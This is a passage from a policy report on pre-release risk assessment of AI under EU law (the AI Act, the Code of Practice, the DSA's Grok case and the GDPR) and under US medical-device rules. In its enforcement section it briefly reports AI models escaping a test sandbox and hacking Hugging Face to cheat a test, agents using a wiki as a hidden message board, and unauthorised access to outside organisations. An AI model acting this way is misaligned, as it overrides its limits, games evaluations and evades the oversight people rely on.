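The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends whether they will cross it. Recital 112, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* prints beside the article, gives this as a reason for early notice. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before its release.

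When notifying the Commission, the developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the additional duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An open-source licence does not exempt a systemic-risk model from any of these duties.

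A compute threshold is useful because developers can apply it before they have a finished model to test, but compute is only a proxy for capability. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice criticised the threshold in July 2025, in a statement on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed it within a few years. The threshold could also miss capable models, since better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, but a year after the warning it was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated law.

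Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The exam-marking company would use far less than that.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page sets out four duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk:

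- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

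The Article does not specify which tests to run or what level of risk is unacceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the procedure. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk.

Complying with Article 55 is mandatory, but signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance and argue that they are adequate. The Code is an interim measure until a harmonised standard exists. Its legal effect is weaker, because only a standard gives the company a presumption of conformity.

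*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI therefore has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

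Refusing to sign the Code is legal and carries no fine, and the consequences look manageable for a company with Meta's legal department. Christoph writes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code can expect closer supervision, with more requests for information that they have to answer in more detail. For a year, until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, and companies outside the Code missed this leniency. If the Commission fines a provider, Article 101 requires it to take commitments under the Code into account.

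### Listing and measuring the risks

The developer in the example has signed, so it must first write a safety and security framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risk for all its models. In the framework, the developer states when it will run quick tests during training, which results would require stronger safeguards, and when it expects its models to reach the next level of danger. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

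Next, the developer lists the risks. Four of them are compulsory for every signatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The developer must also consider other possible harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and decide which are systemic for this model. The compulsory list prevents a company from leaving out the risk on which its model performs worst.

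For each risk, the developer writes scenarios. For example, a model that is good at programming might help a criminal gang find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write the code to exploit it. In risk modelling, the developer breaks this scenario into steps to examine separately, such as whether the model finds the flaw, whether the exploit works, whether the gang gets past the model's safeguards, and how many hospitals use the software. The developer also gathers evidence that doesn't depend on its own model, such as data on past attacks and interviews with experts.

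Evaluations then measure some of these steps. The developer could give the model a copy of hospital software with known flaws and count how many it exploits, or compare how far novices get with and without the model's help. The Code also requires open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks can only reveal dangers its designers thought of. Testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, since a poorly written prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Although the duties apply to the model, the assessment must also consider the software around it, as far as the developer can foresee that software.

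Finally, the developer estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The Code allows the estimate to be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a pairing such as an unlikely event with a high impact. This makes different companies' estimates hard to compare.

### Deciding whether to release

The developer must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For example, a model might reach a cyber offence tier if it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-protected software without human help. The developer must define at least one tier that its model has not reached, so that there is always a further warning threshold.

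The developer then adds a safety margin, because testers may have underestimated the model, its abilities may improve after the assessment, or users may get around its safeguards. If the model solved nearly all the tasks just below a tier, a sensible developer would treat it as having reached that tier.

Under the Code, the developer may proceed only if it judges both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For instance, it might offer the strongest hacking abilities only to vetted security firms. But the developer sets the tiers itself, much as the exam-marking company chose its own limit for bias, so two signatories could test equally capable models and reach different decisions while both following their own frameworks.

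The Code tries to separate the people who assess risk from those who want to release the model. Large signatories can meet its rules on responsibility partly by giving risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development, though that executive still works for the company.

### When outsiders test the model

Under the Code, independent external evaluators should test the model before release, in addition to the developer's own staff. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions. The first applies when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an existing model whose risks count as acceptable. The second applies when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

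The exemption for comparable models saves repeating work on small updates. The one for a failed search is more troubling, because qualified evaluators are scarce, and a developer with a fixed launch date has little reason to wait for one. Either way, the developer must justify the absence of outsiders to the AI Office. (How evaluators work inside AI companies is a subject of its own.)

Outside testing continues after release, when the public is already using the model. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to a safe one. Evaluators may publish their findings. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

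### The report to the AI Office

The developer presents its findings in a Model Report, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes the evaluation results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The examples let the AI Office check, to some extent, whether a score means what the developer claims. Five examples won't reveal a rare failure, but the Office can ask for more.

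The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. People could then use the model for up to three weeks before the Office saw the detailed test results.

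A developer does not need a licence or any other approval from the AI Office before releasing a model. The Office can object early because it has known about the model since the notification, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

After release, the developer has to update the report when something undermines its reasoning. For its most capable models it must normally do so at least every six months. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

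| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

### The Commission's powers

The Commission enforces these rules directly, through the AI Office, instead of leaving them to 27 national authorities. It can begin by requesting documents and information under Article 91. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

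If the information is not enough, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Recall would work for the developer in the example, which runs the model on its own computers, but would work badly once thousands of people had downloaded a model.

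The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. The same limit applies to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one for those breaches, 1% or €7.5 million.

### Enforcement since August 2026

A few days before these powers began, an AI evaluation caused the kind of harm that evaluations are meant to prevent. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test.

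The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the subjects included protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

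The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after further incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported on time.

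By October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of reporting by Euronews. In November the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Public accounts do not make clear whether the November questions were a formal request under Article 91.

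By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines, no orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and no evaluations under Article 92. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. This does not show that the Commission had used its power to demand access.

Whether the Act covers models that escape during testing is also disputed. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from development, and the Code covers a model's whole life. The Commission's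 case is easier if the model was already on the market when it escaped. If the exclusion protects unreleased models, the Act has a gap in the period when developers run their most dangerous tests.

### Too few people, and the case for talking first

The unit that evaluates these models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers, which would mean about two to seven staff per provider if the unit did nothing else. The drafters had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, because the Office competes with AI companies for the same specialists. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

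The AI Office's workload is also growing, because it now supervises many AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The Scientific Panel and a new lead scientific adviser add expertise, but they can't replace full-time staff who read Model Reports and rerun tests.

Most of the evidence about general-purpose models comes from the companies that provide them. An open letter by Pour Demain and other groups, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Without that capacity, the AI Office can check that a Model Report is complete but has difficulty telling whether it is true.

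The Office prefers to use what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's practices with the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official FAQ, describes them as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for when dialogue is not enough. Dialogue suits this work because the developer knows far more about its model than the Office does, testing methods change quickly, and an engineer may explain a weakness in a meeting that a lawyer would leave out of a formal reply. It can also begin before release, when changing the model is cheapest, and may avoid a contested case, on which a small office could easily spend a year.

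The drawback is that outsiders can't see what the companies promised or whether they kept their word. If the AI Office did find the companies' documents insufficient, the October requests also suggest that voluntary disclosure has limits. Christoph compares the situation with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened formal proceedings against large platforms within months, though it imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph argues that those proceedings alone made platforms take compliance more seriously.

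During a structured dialogue under Article 93 of the AI Act, a company can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding without first proving a breach. OpenAI could, for example, commit to testing models with strong hacking abilities only on computers with no internet connection. A binding commitment would take the AI Office less work than a fine, and it would apply before the next release.

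## Grok on X and the risk assessment required before launch

When a social media platform adds an AI model to its service, EU law imposes duties beyond those the AI Act places on model developers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation on online services, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a major new function before they launch it. In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating whether X, Elon Musk's social media platform, had done this for Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI.

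### How the case began

X has offered Grok on its platform since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). Users could generate text and images with it and get background information on other people's posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, many users gave Grok photographs of real people, including children, and asked it to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, by the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

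According to the German broadcaster DW, X responded publicly on 14 January by announcing that xAI had restricted image editing and had blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing in places where this is illegal. X did not list the places.

The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X may have neglected its duties to assess and reduce the risks of Grok on its platform and to send the Commission a report on those risks before deploying Grok's functions. DW reports that a senior official told reporters the new restrictions were welcome but did not resolve every problem. The official also saw grounds to believe that X had not assessed the risks when it rolled out the functions.

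On the same day, the Commission extended an older investigation of X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees. X was moving to a recommender based on Grok, so the same AI could create an image and help spread it.

MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* notes that French authorities reportedly raided X's Paris office, that two British regulators and Ireland's data-protection authority opened investigations, and that campaigners went to court in Amsterdam. Only the Commission can pursue the suspected DSA breaches, however, because national DSA regulators lose competence over a suspected breach once the Commission opens proceedings on it.

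### What the platform has to assess

The DSA's strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess their systemic risks every year. In the DSA, systemic risk means harm to society that arises from how a very large platform works or how people use it. The platform must also make an assessment before it deploys any function "likely to have a critical impact" on these risks. Article 34 puts the risks into four groups:

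- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and the rights of the child;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being.

The platform must consider the severity and probability of each risk. It must also consider how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and terms of use affect the risk, and how people might deliberately misuse the service.

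For Grok's image editing, the assessment could have started with the case of a teenager who posts a classmate's holiday photograph and asks Grok to remove the clothes. The harm is severe, and nobody can reliably take back a picture that others have copied. To estimate how likely it was, X could have tested how often Grok obeyed such requests, in several languages and with the obvious words left out, using photographs of adults who had agreed to the test. X would also have had to assess how its platform spreads the pictures. If Grok posts its answer in public, directly below the victim's photograph, the victim's friends will see it, and the recommender may show it to thousands of strangers.

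According to MediaLaws, the legal test is whether the platform could have foreseen the risk, not whether it intended every harmful image. X could not easily argue that the risk was unforeseeable, because non-consensual pornography is one of the best-documented risks of image generators.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. X could, for instance, have made Grok refuse to edit photographs of real people, or shown each edited picture only to the user who asked for it. Article 42 requires the platform to send its results to the Commission. The trade site PPC Land reports that the Commission suspects breaches of all three articles.

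The DSA does not define "critical impact", so the platform makes the first judgement about whether a new function needs a risk assessment. An improved spelling checker clearly doesn't. An AI tool that summarises posts is harder to classify, because it might distort news about an election. A tool that lets millions of users alter photographs of real people and publish the results clearly needs an assessment.

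### Who audits the assessment

Article 37 requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its DSA duties, including the risk assessment, and give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous twelve months. Their fee must not depend on the result, and the same firm may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion is not "positive", the platform has one month to explain how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or justify not following them.

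The platform faces more outside checking than the exam-marking company does under the AI Act, but the checking comes after launch. No auditor has to review the risk assessment beforehand, and the platform can release the function as soon as it sends in its report, without the Commission's approval. The public waits longest to see the risk reports, because the platform may withhold them until three months after it receives the audit report.

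The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

### Leaving Grok out of the assessment

Vergnolle found that X neither mentioned nor assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports. The first report was due in August 2023, before Grok was on the platform, but the omission from the later two is much harder to explain. Vergnolle has not yet published the full study, but anyone can check the finding against X's public reports.

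X did assess the spread of child sexual abuse material in general. In one report it called this a "highly adversarial area", meaning that offenders try to get around the safeguards, but it judged that its controls managed the risk and rated it a "low risk item". The rating appears to describe residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are applied. Controls that work for uploaded photographs may do nothing about AI-generated images. For example, many platforms compare uploads with a database of known abuse images, but this method cannot recognise a newly generated one.

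Vergnolle writes that X also took a narrow view of protecting minors, concentrating on age checks and on minors' access to the platform. An age check does not protect a child whose photograph a stranger uploads to Grok, because that child may never have had an X account.

Choosing the scope is the first step of an assessment. Because X left Grok out, it had no list of Grok's hazards to test for, no results to judge unacceptable and no reason to add safeguards. A report with such an omission can be accurate in every sentence and still be useless for the risk that matters most. An auditor who starts from the platform's own list of services may confirm that the platform carefully assessed everything else. The exam-marking company could choose a generous error threshold, but it had to include the exam marker in its assessment.

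Article 34 covers the platform's service and its related systems, including algorithmic ones, so whether X was allowed to leave Grok out of its risk assessment depends on what counts as a related system. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X could reply that xAI develops Grok and also offers it separately from the platform. That argument has some force for a stand-alone app, whose users may never open X, but very little for the version that answers people inside X.

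Vergnolle wants the Commission to use this case to define what counts as a related system. A definition would help, though companies will keep inventing products that fall just outside it. The Commission could also ask platforms to list every AI function they offer and explain why they left any of them out of the risk assessment. The AI Act already requires something similar of providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk category.

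The Commission shares some responsibility for the gap. It received X's reports, and Grok was visible to anyone who used the platform.

### TikTok Lite, a faster case

The Commission had dealt with a missing pre-launch assessment once before, much more quickly. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok's own coins, according to Lacourt (2024), in *[EU] TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*. The Commission worried that the rewards would be addictive, especially for minors.

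On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok did not comply. Five days later the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme, and on 24 April it noted that TikTok had suspended it voluntarily. In August TikTok promised never to bring the programme back to the EU or launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made these promises legally binding and closed the case after 105 days (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). TikTok told Fortune (2024) that it was pleased with the amicable outcome.

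The Commission asked TikTok for a risk assessment report that should already have existed, and TikTok didn't produce it. The Commission did not have to prove that any teenager had become addicted. The main practical advantage of requiring an assessment before launch is that a regulator can act on a missing report long before anyone can measure the harm.

The Grok case is harder in some ways than the TikTok case. TikTok's rewards programme was a few weeks old, ran in two countries and was easy to remove from the app. Grok had been part of X since 2024, and X has far more to lose by withdrawing it. The harm had also already happened, so a promise about future conduct would do little to address it. But these difficulties exist partly because the Commission waited. If it had insisted on seeing a risk assessment when X introduced Grok's image functions, it could have found the gap before users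 had made thousands of abusive pictures.

### Where the Grok case stands

Vergnolle still treated the investigation as open on 3 December 2026, 311 days after it began, and the Commission had announced no decision. According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the Commission can impose measures on X while the investigation is open if the platform makes no significant changes, or accept commitments from X, as it did from TikTok.

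X's €120 million DSA fine in late 2025 came from a different case, about the blue check marks on user accounts, among other things. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in that case in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US government applied in September to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The investigation behind that fine took two years. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

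A case against Meta gives some idea of how the Commission judges a risk assessment that does exist. On 3 December 2026, the Commission published preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified this risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. But according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not properly assess how severe and probable the harm was, and gave too little attention to known tricks such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending investments. Meta can still reply before any final decision.

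A platform therefore can't satisfy the Commission just by mentioning a risk. Proving that X made no assessment should be easier than proving that Meta made a poor one, unless X persuades the Commission or a court that it wasn't required to make one. But the Meta proceedings took more than two and a half years to reach this preliminary stage, and a platform can launch several generations of an AI product in that time.

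### The ban on sexual-image tools

While the Grok investigation continued, EU legislators banned the kind of tool at issue. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that also delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the Act. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), one covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit and freely given consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

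Companies may not sell such systems in the EU, and nobody may use them there. The maximum fines are the same as for the Act's other banned practices. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the AI Office enforce the bans, and victims can also go directly to court.

The ban also affects companies that never meant to build a "nudification" app, a tool for undressing people in photographs. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put AI systems on the EU market without adequate safeguards against creating this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The provider of a general image generator can hardly know whether its safeguards are adequate unless someone tries to defeat them before release, so the ban in effect creates a need for pre-release testing.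 Testing for child abuse material is legally risky, because in many countries a tester who generated an image could be committing a crime. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is the best approach when the EU has not vigorously enforced the ones it has. MediaLaws likewise finds ample legal grounds for action in existing law and sees enforcement as the real problem. Commissioner Virkkunen defends the ban, arguing that taking images down afterwards or labelling them as artificial is "not nearly enough".

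Virkkunen's argument works well against rules on removing or labelling images, but less well against the DSA's pre-launch duty, which exists so that platforms act before anyone is harmed. Proper enforcement of that duty might have been enough in the case of Grok on X.

The better argument for the ban is that the DSA's duty to assess risk covers only very large platforms and search engines, whereas a few people with a small website can run a nudification app. A ban is also simpler to apply, because an authority has to show what the tool does, not that someone assessed it badly. The ban still has to be enforced, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after it took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the Commission's own first step relied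 on the older DSA, which it used to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed and reduced the risk of spreading such apps.

### The data protection impact assessment

Since 2018, Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Using new technology makes a high risk more likely. In the assessment, the organisation describes what it will do with the data, considers whether this is necessary and proportionate, estimates the risks and chooses safeguards. If the risk would remain high even with safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data-protection authority before it starts processing. The organisation does not have to publish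 the assessment. The maximum fine for skipping the assessment is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An AI developer can face this duty long before release. Training a model on text about identifiable people already counts as processing personal data, so a developer that needs an assessment must finish it before training begins.

On 12 September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) announced an inquiry into whether Google had met any duty to carry out an impact assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop its language model PaLM 2. The Irish authority leads many such cases because large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Google had presented PaLM 2 in 2023 as the basis for more than 25 products and features, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC probes Google’s AI model over personal data collection*. GZERO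 Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google’s AI models* notes that Google had largely replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini by the time the inquiry opened.

By early December 2026, almost 27 months later, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had announced no outcome in its PaLM 2 inquiry. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the large inquiries that reached a key stage in 2025, and PaLM 2 is not among them. The Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million in September 2026, but that decision concerned location data.

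A ruling on PaLM 2 will come too late to change how Google trained it, but it could settle whether developers must complete an impact assessment before training a large model on personal data. That question matters for every model now in development. In April 2025 the Irish authority also opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to develop the Grok models, and it was still gathering information at the end of that year.

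## AI medical devices, which both the EU and the US review before sale

Unlike the products in the cases so far, most AI medical devices need outside approval before release. Suppose a company develops software that reads chest CT scans and marks spots that may be lung cancer. A radiologist reviews the scan and the marks, then decides whether to call the patient back. Before the company can sell the software, a notified body has to certify it in the EU, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise it in the US.

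Software that checks scans for cancer can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, and its accuracy figures can mislead. Suppose it catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If half the scans in the company's test show cancer, nine out of ten flagged patients have it. But if only 1 in 100 patients in an ordinary hospital has cancer, 10,000 scans produce 90 correct alarms, 10 missed cancers and 990 false alarms, so only about one in twelve flagged patients has cancer. A reviewer therefore needs to know which patients the company tested the software on, as well as its accuracy figures.

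### The risk class and the notified body

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed lung cancer can be fatal, so a strict reading would put the software in class III. The company will probably argue for IIb because a radiologist also reads the scan, but a notified body must assess the software in either class.

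The company chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other private audits, though national authorities designate and supervise these bodies. The notified body first audits the quality management system. Its auditors visit the company and check, for example, who approves a new software version and what happens when a hospital complains about a missed tumour. The notified body also reviews the technical file, which contains the intended purpose, design, risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence. It reads the file of every class III device but only samples the files of class IIa and IIb devices, so a large manufacturer may sell a device whose file no outsider has read.

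Under EU guidance for medical software, a company whose software looks for spots on scans as a sign of cancer must show that the spots do indicate cancer, that the software finds them reliably, and that its output is useful for the intended patients when the intended users work with it. The company can often show this with old scans for which the diagnosis is known. The EU Medical Device Regulation normally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices, with exceptions. The company may also rely on data from an equivalent device, but it needs sufficient access to those data, and a competitor has little reason to share them.

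A certificate lasts at most five years. During that time the notified body audits the company at least once a year and makes at least one unannounced visit.

### Adding the AI Act to device law

The software is also high-risk under the AI Act because it needs a notified body, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. From 2 August 2028, it must meet the same requirements as the exam marker. The notified body checks these requirements as part of the device assessment rather than in a separate procedure, and the company can cover them in its existing quality system and technical file.

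The device industry wanted the 2026 Digital Omnibus to leave AI in medical devices to device law alone. Parliament had proposed this, but the final compromise did so for machinery and kept medical devices under both device law and the AI Act. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the industry association MedTech Europe, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany.

Device makers may be spared some duplicate work. The new Article 2(13), in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Until it does, it is unclear how much of the overlap will be removed. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only makes a scanner more convenient to use may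 fall outside the high-risk category. That change doesn't apply to the cancer software, because the software is itself the medical device.

According to the Omnibus's recitals, notified bodies that already assess medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI duties for devices begin. The bodies will then need a designation under the AI Act itself. The Omnibus simplifies the application, but if many bodies apply late, device makers could have to wait for the few that are ready.

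The industry group DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that avoiding double assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The estimate comes from a lobby group and concerns machinery, so it is at best a rough guide to what device makers still have to pay. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the primary framework and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent, but the proposal is still pending. It would be wasteful to make a company prove the same thing twice, but device law concentrates on health and safety, so the merged rules should keep the AI Act's duty to look for discriminatory bias.

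### Three routes through the FDA

In the US, the evidence a company needs depends largely on whether something similar is already on sale.

| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | FDA's target for a decision | Standard fee, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is legally on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device | 90 days | $24,335 |
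| De Novo classification | The device is of a new type with low to moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with controls for the new type | 150 days | $162,235 |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Its own valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies | 180 days, longer with an advisory panel | $540,783 |

The targets leave out the time the FDA spends waiting for a company's answers.

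A device that gets through De Novo can serve as the comparison, or "predicate", for later devices that take the 510(k) route. In 2018, the FDA used De Novo to classify software from the company Viz.AI that alerts specialists to a suspected stroke. The company had tested its algorithm on 300 brain scans against the readings of two neuroradiologists. After the classification, competitors could seek 510(k) clearance by showing that their products were similar enough to Viz.AI's.

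The cancer software would probably take the 510(k) route too. The company would choose a cleared product with the same intended use and show that any technical differences do not raise new kinds of safety questions. It would typically test the software on scans with known diagnoses, and perhaps have radiologists read the same scans with and without it. It would not normally have to show that using the software helps patients live longer.

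This saves the company from repeating established work, but small differences can add up. If each product in a chain of predicates is slightly worse than the one before it, the fifth may be clearly worse than the product whose evidence the FDA examined most closely. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can also pass along the chain, and that many predicates lack rigorous clinical validation themselves.

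### Approving future changes in advance

A company that sells an AI medical device may want to retrain its model every few months. In the US, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a company to include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the planned changes without applying again.

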